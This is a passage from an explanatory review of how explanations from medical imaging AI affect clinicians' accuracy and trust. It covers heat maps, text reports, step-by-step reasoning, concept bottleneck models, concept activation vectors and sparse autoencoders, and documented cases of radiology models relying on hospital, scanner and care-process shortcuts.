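The trial may, however, understate how much heat maps can help. Two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be biased by patient demographics, and people have less reason to be careful in a web survey than with a real patient. Radiologists, who read films all day, might also be quicker to notice when a heat map highlights the bones. The trial did not test whether clinicians could learn to use heat maps better, so Cinà and colleagues' argument for training users remains open. But a hospital that buys a model today will have mostly untrained users.

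### Heat maps and text

Newer software can explain its diagnosis in sentences, which physicians tend to prefer. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested whether this preference is justified. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest radiographs but were mostly not radiologists. Each participant read 80 radiographs, each time with the AI's advice. The advice came alone for 20 radiographs, with a heat map for 20, with a text explanation for 20 and with both for 20. Grad-CAM produced the heat maps, and a model trained on radiologists' reports generated the text. The researchers selected the cases so that 70% of the advice was correct. Three experienced radiologists also rated, from 1 to 7, how much correct information each explanation contained.

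Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. They took 42.8 seconds per film with text, 39.6 with a heat map and 36.0 without an explanation.

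Explanations with more correct information helped participants when the advice was right, but made the advice more convincing when it was wrong. With text explanations, participants were 10.1% more likely to accept wrong advice when it came with a relatively correct explanation than when it came with none. For example, a sentence may accurately describe a shadow in the right lower lobe but attribute it to the wrong disease. A poor explanation of wrong advice is more useful because it can alert the reader.

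Over all cases, combining a heat map with text brought no significant gain in accuracy. The combination did best when a good explanation came with right advice or a poor one with wrong advice, raising accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. Kayser and colleagues conclude that the two forms complement each other, but a physician can't pick out these cases without knowing whether the advice is right.

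Participants may also have done better with heat maps when the advice was wrong partly because they disliked them. On average, they ranked the model with heat maps last, behind the one without explanations, and thought it 17% less accurate than the model with text, although all four models were equally accurate. Distrust protects people from wrong advice but also leads them to reject some correct advice. In line with this, when correct advice came with a poor explanation, participants did 6.6 points worse with heat maps than with text.

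In contrast, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) found that heat maps led to the most false diagnoses of the formats it compared, and a box with a written report led to the fewest. Even with the box and report, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis per format, so a single difficult image could have changed the ranking. Averaged over all formats, about half of the physicians trusted the false diagnoses.

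A reference to the literature can be as persuasive as a fluent explanation. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 physicians, not specifically in radiology, who answered questions before and after seeing a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Among those who were initially wrong, 34% adopted correct advice without a supporting citation and 77% adopted it with one. Among those who were initially right, 92% resisted wrong advice without a citation, but only 35% resisted it with one. The questions with cited and uncited advice may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern is consistent with physicians treating the presence of a citation as a substitute for checking it.

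### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reported the most favourable result for explanations. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, typing the diagnosis freely instead of choosing from a list. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The other three groups received output from GPT-4, which is now an old model:

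- 24 radiologists received one diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- 30 received a differential diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diseases with a short justification for each.
- 23 received a chain of thought, in which the model set out its reasoning step by step before it named a disease.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list (3.2 to 16.3). Neither the bare diagnosis nor the list significantly improved accuracy compared with no AI. The researchers conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

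The results for wrong advice only weakly support that conclusion. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. When a wrong diagnosis came with only a brief explanation, they followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning therefore made them no better at rejecting errors than a brief explanation did. It looks good only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, whose wrong first choice radiologists adopted in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options seem complete, so physicians stop looking for a sixth, which is a plausible reason to be careful with lists.

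The groups also received advice of different accuracy. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. The first diagnosis on its list was right in 65%. The 5-point gap between step-by-step reasoning and a bare diagnosis would raise radiologists' accuracy by up to 4.5 points if they follow about 90% of correct advice and would otherwise have missed the extra cases. This could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a bare diagnosis.

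The researchers checked for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with a bare diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. They point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where the support made the largest difference. However, the formats also differed in the correctness of their content in the excluded cases, so those cases can't show the effect of presentation alone. The trial is good evidence for asking a model to reason before it answers, since its answers may then be better, but weak evidence that reading the reasoning helps radiologists judge those answers.

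### The trials compared

The figures below are accuracies or differences in accuracy, except those from the last two studies, which measure how often physicians followed or resisted the advice.

| Study | Readers | Explanation | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 222 radiologists and other physicians | Annotation, against advice alone | Radiologists +3.4 points (not significant), others +5.7 | Not tested |
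| ChestAId trial | 132 radiologists, 88 other physicians | Box, against a comparison image | 92.8% against 85.3% | 23.6% against 26.1% (not significant) |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Heat map, against advice alone | Standard model: 77.4% against 75.9% | Biased model: 63.9% against 61.7% (not significant) |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and students | Text, against a heat map | +6.6 points where the explanation was poor | −6.2 points |
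| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Step-by-step reasoning, against a bare diagnosis | Followed 91–94%, against 81–90% | Followed 30%, against 25–31% |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | 46 physicians | Citation, against none | Adopted 77%, against 34% | Resisted 35%, against 92% |

No explanation in the table clearly improved on plain advice when the advice was wrong. However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a study with right and wrong recommendations in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance. The review also lists that study among three that found over-reliance or a related bias. These findings can both be true, because if most recommendations are correct, clinicians who agree more readily score higher overall even though they also accept more wrong recommendations.

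Several of the missing effects may be real but too small for these trials to detect. In the ChestAId trial, physicians saw wrong advice only 429 times. If we treat these readings as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 6 points in favour of the box to 11 points in favour of the comparison image. The box could therefore do substantial harm with wrong advice without this trial having shown it. The number of readings needed per group, for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference d around an accuracy p, is roughly

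n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

For an accuracy of 25% and a difference of 2.5 points, this gives about 4,700 readings per group. With two wrong cases per physician, each group would need about 2,350 physicians.

The results of Gaube and colleagues do not establish that annotations help other physicians more than radiologists, despite the title of their paper. Their p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly −1 to 8 points for radiologists and 0 to 11 for the others, which overlap almost entirely. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues was large enough that it would very likely have detected a recovery of all 11.3 points, but it could have missed a recovery of two or three. The trial by Spitzer and colleagues had too few radiologists in each group (23 to 30) to reliably detect differences much smaller than seven points, so the bare diagnosis and the list may well have helped a little.

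Researchers could save physicians' time by giving each of them more wrong advice, but physicians who see too many errors will stop trusting the product. Recruiting more physicians does not make up for having few cases. The six films that Gaube and colleagues analysed and the eight in the ChestAId trial appear to come from the same earlier study, so the two trials together include far fewer chest radiographs than physicians. In both trials, the effect of the explanation differed noticeably from film to film.

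## Explanations in anatomical and clinical terms

With a heat map, the physician has to work out what the model detected in the coloured area. Explanations in anatomical or clinical terms supply a name, such as "right lower zone" or "pleural effusion", which a radiologist can check against the image. Researchers call a named clinical feature a concept when a model detects it or they test a model for it. Developers can get from pixels to such names in four ways: they can add up attribution by anatomical region, build a model that predicts named findings before it predicts the disease, look for concepts inside a finished model, or have a model write text. With any of these methods, a name can describe the image correctly but misrepresent what the model detected.

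### Attribution added up by region

The simplest approach starts from an ordinary heat map. A segmentation model, which outlines organs, divides the radiograph into regions, and software adds up the attribution in each one. The result is a short list instead of a picture. Large regions collect more attribution simply because they are large, so it helps to calculate a density as well:

density = share of the attribution in the region / share of the image area in the region

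A uniform heat map gives every region a density of 1. In the following invented example, a model has reported pneumonia on a film that has a side marker, the small L or R that shows which side is the patient's left or right.

| Region | Share of attribution | Share of area | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Heart | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Side marker | 8% | 0.5% | 16 |
| Rest of the image | 12% | 49.5% | 0.24 |

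The lungs have the largest total attribution, so a summary such as "mainly the lungs" would reassure a radiologist. But the marker has the highest attribution density, at 16 compared with 1.5 for the lungs. Software should display both figures so that radiologists can see that most of the attribution is in the lungs but that it is most concentrated in the marker. Neither figure proves that the diagnosis depends on the marker, so an auditor still has to cover the marker and check whether the diagnosis changes.

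Density is also unreliable for regions smaller than a cell of the heat map's own grid. One cell of a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid covers 2% of the image, four times the area of this marker. If the marker's cell holds 8% of the attribution and the software spreads it evenly over the cell, the marker gets only 2%, which lowers its density from 16 to about 4. Methods that produce negative values, such as Integrated Gradients, need separate totals for positive and negative attribution. Otherwise, a lung with 30 points for pneumonia and 28 against it looks almost irrelevant because the two nearly cancel.

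Chapagai and colleagues' anatomical enrichment is this density calculated for a single region, the whole chest. Dividing by area matters when an auditor compares hospitals, because some frame the chest more tightly than others. The outlines also need checking. For the two outside sites, the researchers rejected any outline that lacked a lung or the heart, or in which the lungs filled less than 10% or more than 70% of the image. They also extended the region at the lower corners of the lungs, where fluid collects and a simpler outline would have cut it off. The region then contained, on average, at least 96% of the area that radiologists had marked as diseased.

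Even with good outlines, selecting reports by density did little to reduce the share of false alarms. At the Hanoi hospitals, where density was most informative, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reports were false alarms. Keeping the half with the highest density reduced this to 50.3%, while keeping the half whose scores were furthest above the threshold reduced it to 42.1%.

Smaller regions might work better than one region for the whole chest, but an organ's name is still a vague location. For *CLARiTy* (2025), which describes a vision transformer for chest radiographs, a radiologist listed the anatomical regions where each finding can occur. The combined regions covered 26% of the image on average. Their IoU with boxes around the actual findings was 0.19, and only 0.02 for nodules. A radiologist therefore can't tell from a region total for "left lung" whether the model used the nodule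 or something else in the same lung, such as a chest drain.

Zones are safer names than lobes for places on a frontal radiograph, where the lobes of the lung overlap. The lower lobe reaches up behind the others, so a single pixel may show tissue from two lobes. A radiologist can often infer the lobe from a side view or from which border of the heart or diaphragm is blurred, but software that only adds up pixels can't. *Eyes on the Image* (2025) divides each lung into an upper, a middle and a lower zone, above, at and below the level of the hilum, where the large vessels and airways enter the lung. The zones are part of a list of 17 chest regions that also includes the heart's outline and the corners where the diaphragm meets the chest wall.

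Each point on a CT scan belongs to one structure, so overlap is not a problem. *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (2024) added up attributions by organ for a model that outlines anatomy on CT scans. The model outlined the ribs mostly from the ribs themselves, but the heart and lungs contributed heavily to its outline of the pulmonary veins. This is reasonable because those veins run from the lungs to the heart, and an anatomist can judge it without knowing about neural networks. For brain MRI, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) averaged attribution over the 95 regions of a brain atlas as part of a method for finding shortcuts.

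Software computes region totals from a heat map, so any fault in the map carries over to the totals. An alternative is to hide a whole region and measure how the output changes. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called MedFocus. It starts from a normal chest radiograph with known outlines and calculates how to move the brightness in that image to match the patient's radiograph, allowing for tissue that disease has added or removed. The outlines move with the brightness, and a second model sharpens them. MedFocus then blackens a box around each of 11 regions in turn and reruns the diagnostic model each time. It also tests a few combinations, such as both lungs together, in case the same disease shows in both.

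This takes little more than a dozen runs of the model. Named regions also make exact Shapley values practical to compute. Four regions have only 16 combinations, so software can run the model on all of them instead of a sample.

### Predicting named findings first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks whose diagnosis has to pass through named findings. One part of the network, g, takes the image x and outputs a score for each finding. The other part, f, takes only those scores and outputs the diagnosis:

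ŷ = f(g(x))

They tested the design on 36,369 knee radiographs. The task was to grade osteoarthritis on a four-level version of the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, a standard measure of its severity. The concepts were ten findings, including bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the space between the bones, that radiologists had also scored on each image.

A simplified version with invented weights shows how a clinician can use the findings. Suppose f computes

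grade = 0.5 × narrowing + 0.6 × bone spurs + 0.1 × calcification

and the model scores a patient at 2 for narrowing, 2 for bone spurs and 0 for calcification. The grade is 1.0 + 1.2 + 0 = 2.2. The radiologist looks at the film, decides that the supposed spur is an artefact, and changes its score to 0. The software reruns only the second part and gets a grade of 1.0. The radiologist has learned that most of the grade came from the spur and has corrected it without having to argue with a heat map. In the actual model, f was a small neural network, so the effect of a correction can depend on the other findings.

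When Koh and colleagues replaced mistaken scores with the radiologists' own, the models' predictions became substantially more accurate than those of a standard network. These corrections were simulated and always right, whereas a radiologist at work will sometimes change a score that was already correct. Each correction also fixes the output for only one patient and does not change the model.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knees. The root mean square error, roughly the typical distance from the radiologists' grade, was 0.418 for the best bottleneck models and 0.441 for a standard network. But knees are a favourable case, because radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade. On photographs of 200 bird species, bottleneck models using 112 attributes such as wing colour misclassified 20% to 24% of images, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. Accuracy could fall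 similarly when the evidence for a diagnosis is hard to list as findings, as with a vague shadow that might be pneumonia.

The main weakness of these models is leakage, which occurs when a concept score contains information beyond the finding it is named after. Suppose a model scores whether a bone spur is present, and gives 0.9 to patients with severe arthritis and 0.6 to patients with mild arthritis, all of whom have spurs. Every score correctly indicates a spur, but the second part of the network can also infer the severity from the difference between 0.6 and 0.9. If a hospital marker raised the score from 0.6 to 0.9, the second part could use the marker as a shortcut in the same way, and the explanation would present it as a bone spur.

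How much leaks depends on the training. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures:

- In independent training, the second part learns from the radiologists' true findings and never encounters the first part's scores until both are finished.
- In sequential training, the first part learns to predict the findings, and the second part then learns from its scores.
- In joint training, both parts learn together, and the network minimises the error in the diagnosis plus λ times the error in the findings, where λ is a weight that the developer chooses.

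Joint training pushes the network to adjust the concept scores until they help the diagnosis. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on the same knee data by comparing models trained with a single concept to a predictor that received only the radiologists' true score for that finding. A model without leakage shouldn't do much better than that predictor. The table gives the error in the grade for one of the two least informative findings and for all ten together.

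| | One finding | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| True findings | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44 | 0.42 |

With joint training, a single score was nearly as useful as all ten, so it must have contained far more than the one finding. With any one of the ten concepts, joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, while the true findings gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. A higher λ would probably reduce the leakage, but Margeloiu and colleagues used the value that Koh and colleagues had chosen for good accuracy on both the grade and the findings.

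Sequential training leaked a little, with an error up to 0.09 lower than that of the true finding. Even the independent models had a lower error than the true finding for six of the ten concepts, by 0.05 at most, probably because a continuous score still conveys how pronounced a finding is. On this evidence independent training is the safest choice, and its error on knees was only slightly higher (0.435 against 0.418). An auditor who receives a finished model can round each concept score to the categories that radiologists use and rerun the second part of the model. If the diagnosis becomes much less accurate, the model was relying on the decimals that rounding removed.

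The table also shows that the error would fall to 0.16 with the true findings. Most of the models' error therefore came from misreading the image rather than from combining the findings badly, which is why corrections helped so much.

The first part can still learn a shortcut when it is trained independently. For example, it may learn to score "pleural effusion" from the drain that physicians inserted to treat the effusion. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that concept scores could still look accurate on a test set with the same spurious correlation. Concept scores should therefore go through the same tests as diagnoses, including an external test.

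### Concept activation vectors

Most hospitals receive models that developers trained without named findings. In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method for looking for concepts in such models without retraining them.

An auditor first collects images that show the concept, for example 50 radiographs with pleural effusion, and 50 random ones. The software runs all of them through the network and records the learned features at a chosen layer. It then fits a linear classifier, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the images with effusion. Next, the software takes an image x that belongs to the diagnosis under study, such as pneumonia, and calculates how the model's score h would change if the learned features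 a(x) moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the pneumonia images for which S is positive:

TCAV = number of images with S(x) > 0 / number of images

In a layer with only two learned features, the vector for effusion might be (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of the pneumonia score for one patient is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and more "effusion" would raise the score. If the gradient for another patient is (0.5, −1), then S = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and more "effusion" would lower it. If S is positive for 150 of 200 patients, the TCAV score is 0.75. To check that this result isn't due to chance, the auditor repeats the procedure with many vectors made only from random images and tests whether the TCAV scores for effusion differ from the scores for those random vectors.

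The score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept that slightly raises the pneumonia score in 150 patients gets the same 0.75 as one that determines the diagnosis in all 150. S is also a gradient, so it has the same saturation problem as gradient heat maps. Because the score describes a group of patients, it is more useful to an auditor than to a radiologist reading a single film.

The vector's quality depends on the images used to derive it. If most of the 50 patients with effusion were in intensive care, their films also show tubes and were taken at the bedside, and the vector will mix all three. Choosing comparison images from the same ward would help, but someone has to anticipate the problem. The model may also not represent the concept in a form that a linear classifier can find. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the ten knee findings from a standard network in this way, the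 average error was 0.680, compared with about 0.53 for their bottleneck models. A low TCAV score for bone spurs in that network might mean that spurs did not affect the grade, or that the vector did not represent spurs.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, applied TCAV to a model that estimates age from radiographs of the hand. They calculated scores for clinical concepts and for hospital tags they had planted in the images. They advise that, because of the method's design, the auditor has to know which concept to test for.

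### Sparse autoencoders and who names their features

A sparse autoencoder removes the need to choose concepts in advance. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the learned features of a finished model. Individual learned features are hard to interpret because one feature often responds to several unrelated patterns. The autoencoder rewrites the list of learned features, a, as a much longer list, z, in which nearly all entries are zero for any one image:

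z = ReLU(Wa + b), and a ≈ Dz + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z:

‖a − (Dz + c)‖² + λ Σ z_j

The penalty makes the autoencoder represent each image with only a few active entries. For example, the autoencoder might turn 1,024 learned features into 8,000 entries, of which 40 are active on a given radiograph. Ideally, each entry stands for one recognisable thing, such as a pacemaker or fluid at the base of the lung. Each entry has a direction in the model, a column of D, which can be used in the same way as a concept activation vector.

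The entries come without names, so a researcher labels each one by looking at the images on which it is most active and deciding what they have in common. The label can easily be wrong. Suppose 18 of the 20 top images for entry 512 show a pleural effusion, so the researcher calls it "effusion". But 16 of the 20 also show a chest drain. To decide between the two names, a radiologist selects 100 films with an effusion and no drain and 100 with a drain and no effusion. If entry 512 is active on 12 of the first group and 83 of the second, it should be labelled "chest drain". A model that relies on this entry is using a shortcut, which the label "effusion" would have hidden.

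A developer who has just proposed a label will tend to see it confirmed in the same 20 images. A language model can propose labels for thousands of entries, but it can make the same mistake more often. It is better to give the label and a set of new images to a radiologist who did not choose the label, and ask on which images the entry should be active. Comparing the answers with the entry's actual activity gives a sensitivity and a specificity for the label, as for any diagnostic test. Nobody will check all 8,000 entries, so it makes sense to start with those that change the diagnosis most when switched off.

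Naming a feature correctly still doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish what a model encodes from what it relies on. Achara and colleagues trained two chest radiograph models to detect effusion, one on images in which effusion and the patient's sex were almost perfectly correlated and the other on balanced images. A simple classifier could predict sex from either model's learned features, with an AUC of 0.92 for the first and 0.91 for the second. But the first model did much worse on patients who didn't fit the correlation. This suggests that only the first model relied heavily on sex, although both encoded it.

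Ablation tests more directly whether the model relies on an entry. The software subtracts the entry's contribution, z_j times its column of D, from the learned features and runs the rest of the model. This doesn't remove anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the test would miss a shortcut in that remainder. An auditor can estimate the size of the problem by running the model on the reconstruction alone. If its AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.75, for example, the named features do not account for an important part of the diagnosis. Fel and colleagues at the company Goodfire also used autoencoder features to find and correct a planted spurious correlation in CheXpert radiographs.

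### Written reports linked to the image

Vision-language models produce the explanations that look most like a radiologist's own. They write one word at a time, basing each on the image and the words already written. Hartsock and colleagues report that most of these models write reports on chest radiographs, because large collections of chest images with reports are available for training, and that there has been much less work on CT and MRI. Some models also draw a box around each finding they describe. PadChest-GR, a collection of chest radiographs published in 2025, provides reports with such boxes for training and testing.

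A report with boxes marking its findings is easy to check against the image. A radiologist who reads "shadowing in the right lower zone" can look inside the box and see whether the shadowing is there. But the box is a second output of the same model, not a record of how it wrote the sentence. The wording may also depend little on the image. "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax" appears in so many reports that a language model could produce it regardless of what the image shows, and it would be true for most patients. A correct sentence with a correct box can therefore still be an unfaithful explanation.

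Xiong and colleagues tested whether models' correct answers depend on the relevant part of the image. They asked six openly available vision-language models about three collections of chest radiographs on which experts had drawn boxes around findings. The models answered questions such as "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly in the image?", either with only yes or no or after reasoning step by step. For each correct answer, the researchers used an image editor to replace the contents of the box with normal-looking tissue, then asked the question again. In a separate test, they edited everything outside the box instead. They counted an answer as grounded in the boxed region if the first edit reversed it and the second left it unchanged.

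Pooled over all models and collections, only about 10% of correct answers were grounded, with or without written reasoning, so writing out the reasoning did not make correct answers more likely to depend on the expert's region. The proportion ranged from under 4% to about 34%, depending on the model and the images. MedGemma-4B, a model with medical training, had the highest figure, on radiographs from ImaGenome, a collection with boxes for anatomical regions. On the images from Hanoi, 10% of its correct answers were grounded, hardly better than for general-purpose models.

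The other 90% did not all depend on shortcuts. The questions appear to have covered only findings that the experts had marked, so the correct answer was always yes. A model that tends to answer yes would often be right, and no edit would change its answer. The general-purpose model Gemma3-4B fits this pattern, since it answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly but under 4% of those correct answers were grounded. The image editor may also have left traces of the disease behind. Some legitimate evidence lies outside the box, such as the width of the chest in cardiomegaly, so editing the background could change a well-founded answer. The result still matters to readers of such reports, because an answer that stays at yes after the finding has disappeared is not evidence of the finding, whatever the cause.

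The researchers used the grounded answers, 1,880 without reasoning and 2,060 with it, to test explanation methods, because in these cases they had good reason to believe that the expert's box contained something the model needed. They also asked the models to mark the evidence for their answers. For the answers without reasoning, the models' boxes had an average IoU with the expert's box of only 0.08 on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR and 0.02 on the Hanoi images, so asking a model to mark its evidence is a poor way to locate that evidence.

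MedFocus, which hides named regions, did better. For a written answer it compares how probable each word is with and without the region r:

Δ_r = Σ max(0, log p(word | image) − log p(word | image with r hidden))

If hiding the heart lowers the probability of the answer "yes" from 0.9 to 0.3, Δ is log 3, or about 1.1. If hiding the left lung lowers it only to 0.85, Δ is 0.06, and MedFocus selects the heart as the explanation. Its average IoU with the expert's box was 0.54 on ImaGenome, 0.33 on PadChest-GR and 0.15 on the Hanoi images, compared with 0.34, 0.20 and 0.09 for Grad-CAM. To test whether any black rectangle would have the same effect, the researchers also hid areas of the same size elsewhere, which lowered the probability far less.

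The score on ImaGenome probably overstates how well the method works, because MedFocus took its list of 11 regions from the same collection. On the Hanoi images, ordinary occlusion scored nearly as well, at 0.14. The test also doesn't match what an auditor needs, because it contains only cases in which the model used the right part of the image. The list of regions contains only anatomy, so if a model relied on a word printed in the corner, MedFocus could not name it. At best it would find that no region mattered much and return the whole image. Adding the corners and any visible device to the list would be an easy improvement.

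For longer texts, MedFocus can show which words depend on which region. In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, the early words of the reasoning depended on the lungs and the later, more specific ones on the heart. A radiologist could use this to disregard any sentence that does not depend on the image. However, the method keeps the original text and only recalculates its probability. Once the model has written "the heart is enlarged", the word "cardiomegaly" is likely to follow even if the heart is hidden, so the calculation can understate how much the conclusion depends on the image.

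Long texts cause the opposite problem in the total. MedFocus counts no region as having mattered if the answer stays at least 75% as probable whichever region is hidden. That happened much less often when models reasoned step by step, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models engage more consistently with the anatomy. But the total, Δ, adds up every small drop in probability and ignores every rise. If hiding a region makes each of 100 words 1% less probable, the total corresponds to a text that is 37% as probable, well below the 75% limit. The same 1% drop on a one-word answer would count as no effect. The length of the text could therefore explain much of the difference.

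These tests covered yes-or-no questions. Xiong and colleagues note that testing complete reports would need new ways to establish what is correct and what caused it. Meanwhile, a hospital can run a cruder check: give the software another patient's radiograph, or the same one with the finding removed, and compare the reports sentence by sentence. Kayser and colleagues found that clinicians are more likely to accept wrong advice when it comes with fluent text, which is the main reason to insist on this check.

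### Costs and checks compared

| Approach | Cost in accuracy | What people must annotate | What a clinician can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region totals | None | Organ outlines, to train the segmentation model | Whether the outlines are right and the named region looks abnormal |
| Concept bottleneck | None on knees, 2 to 7 percentage points on birds | Every finding on every training image | Each finding, and how the diagnosis changes when it is corrected |
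| Concept activation vectors | None | A set of example images for each concept | Whether the examples show the concept and little else |
| Sparse autoencoder | None if the original model still makes the diagnosis | Names for the features, and images to test the names | Whether the named feature is present on this film |
| Region-linked text | Depends on the model | Reports with a box for each finding | Whether each sentence and box fits the film |

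Annotation is the main obstacle to using concept bottlenecks. Ten findings on 36,369 knees amount to more than 360,000 scores, and a chest model would need a longer list of findings. Software could extract the findings from written reports, but these labels would contain the same errors as diagnoses extracted that way. Region totals and concept activation vectors take much less work to add to a model a hospital already owns, and they leave its diagnoses unchanged.

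The pneumothorax with a chest drain shows how much the approaches differ. Region totals would indicate the correct side of the chest whether the model had detected the collapsed lung or the drain. A bottleneck that included "visible lung edge" and "chest drain" as findings would separate the two. If training had prevented leakage, a radiologist could then set the drain to zero and see whether the diagnosis changed. If the developers had not listed the drain, its influence might leak into the score for the lung edge. A concept activation vector would test for the drain only if an auditor thought of it. A sparse autoencoder could reveal a drain feature without anyone looking for it, provided that whoever labelled the feature did not mistake it for pneumothorax. A written report might correctly mention both the drain and the collapsed lung even if the model had used only the drain.

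## Shortcuts found in radiology models and how they were exposed

In several documented cases, radiology models relied on something other than disease. One model, for example, treated a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. The best-known cases date from 2018 to 2021 and involve convolutional networks, but researchers have since reported similar patterns in newer models. Heat maps played a smaller part in exposing these shortcuts than one might expect. The most convincing evidence usually came from testing a model on carefully chosen groups of patients or from editing the images.

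### The hospital

Zech and colleagues trained networks of CheXNet's design to detect pneumonia on radiographs from NIH and Mount Sinai. The network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 at NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The one trained on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH. Such drops can have several causes, including differences in labelling. A network trained on images from both hospitals gave a more revealing result, with an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's test images and 0.733 on NIH's, but 0.931 on the two sets combined.

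Combining the test images from the two hospitals raised the AUC because pneumonia labels were almost 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, not because the network got better at finding pneumonia. In about 73% of the pairs used to calculate the combined AUC, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it came from NIH. A model that recognises the hospital can rank all of these pairs correctly without using the lungs. To check this, the researchers scored every patient by the pneumonia rate at their hospital, not the image, and got an AUC of 0.861.

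They then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They drew five samples and trained a network on each. Every sample had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
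| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training images. The more the rates differed, the better it scored on images from those hospitals, but its score in Indiana did not improve. Indiana had few cases, so the decline there from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain. The gap between internal and external results is better supported, since it was statistically significant in all four unequal samples.

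The study is also known for a heat map that highlights a metal token, which technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. The map came from a separate network that the researchers had trained to identify the hospital, although Bell and Wang describe it as a map of the pneumonia model. This separate network was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The map shows that the token can reveal the hospital, but not that the pneumonia model used it. Covering the tokens would probably have done little to hide the hospital. On average, 36 of the 49 cells in the network's grid were each sufficient to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty, perhaps because of differences in image processing or compression.

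### The scanner and the care process

A model trained and used at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without an error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a pneumonia model could score better by recognizing the department. Zech and colleagues noticed only when they went through the images by hand that the two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency department's films with inverted brightness, so that air looked white.

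In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,557 hip radiographs from Mount Sinai, 3% of them with a fracture, to test what models could predict from the image alone. The models predicted fracture, five patient traits (such as age and a recent fall) and 14 features of the care process (such as the scanner, the department and whether the order was urgent), all better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.79 for urgency and 0.78 for fracture. A model given the care-process data without the image predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

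To find out what the image model was using, the researchers changed which films were in the test set but did not alter the images. For each of the 207 films with a fracture, they chose one without a fracture, either at random or from a patient who was similar in a growing number of respects.

| How they chose the films without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
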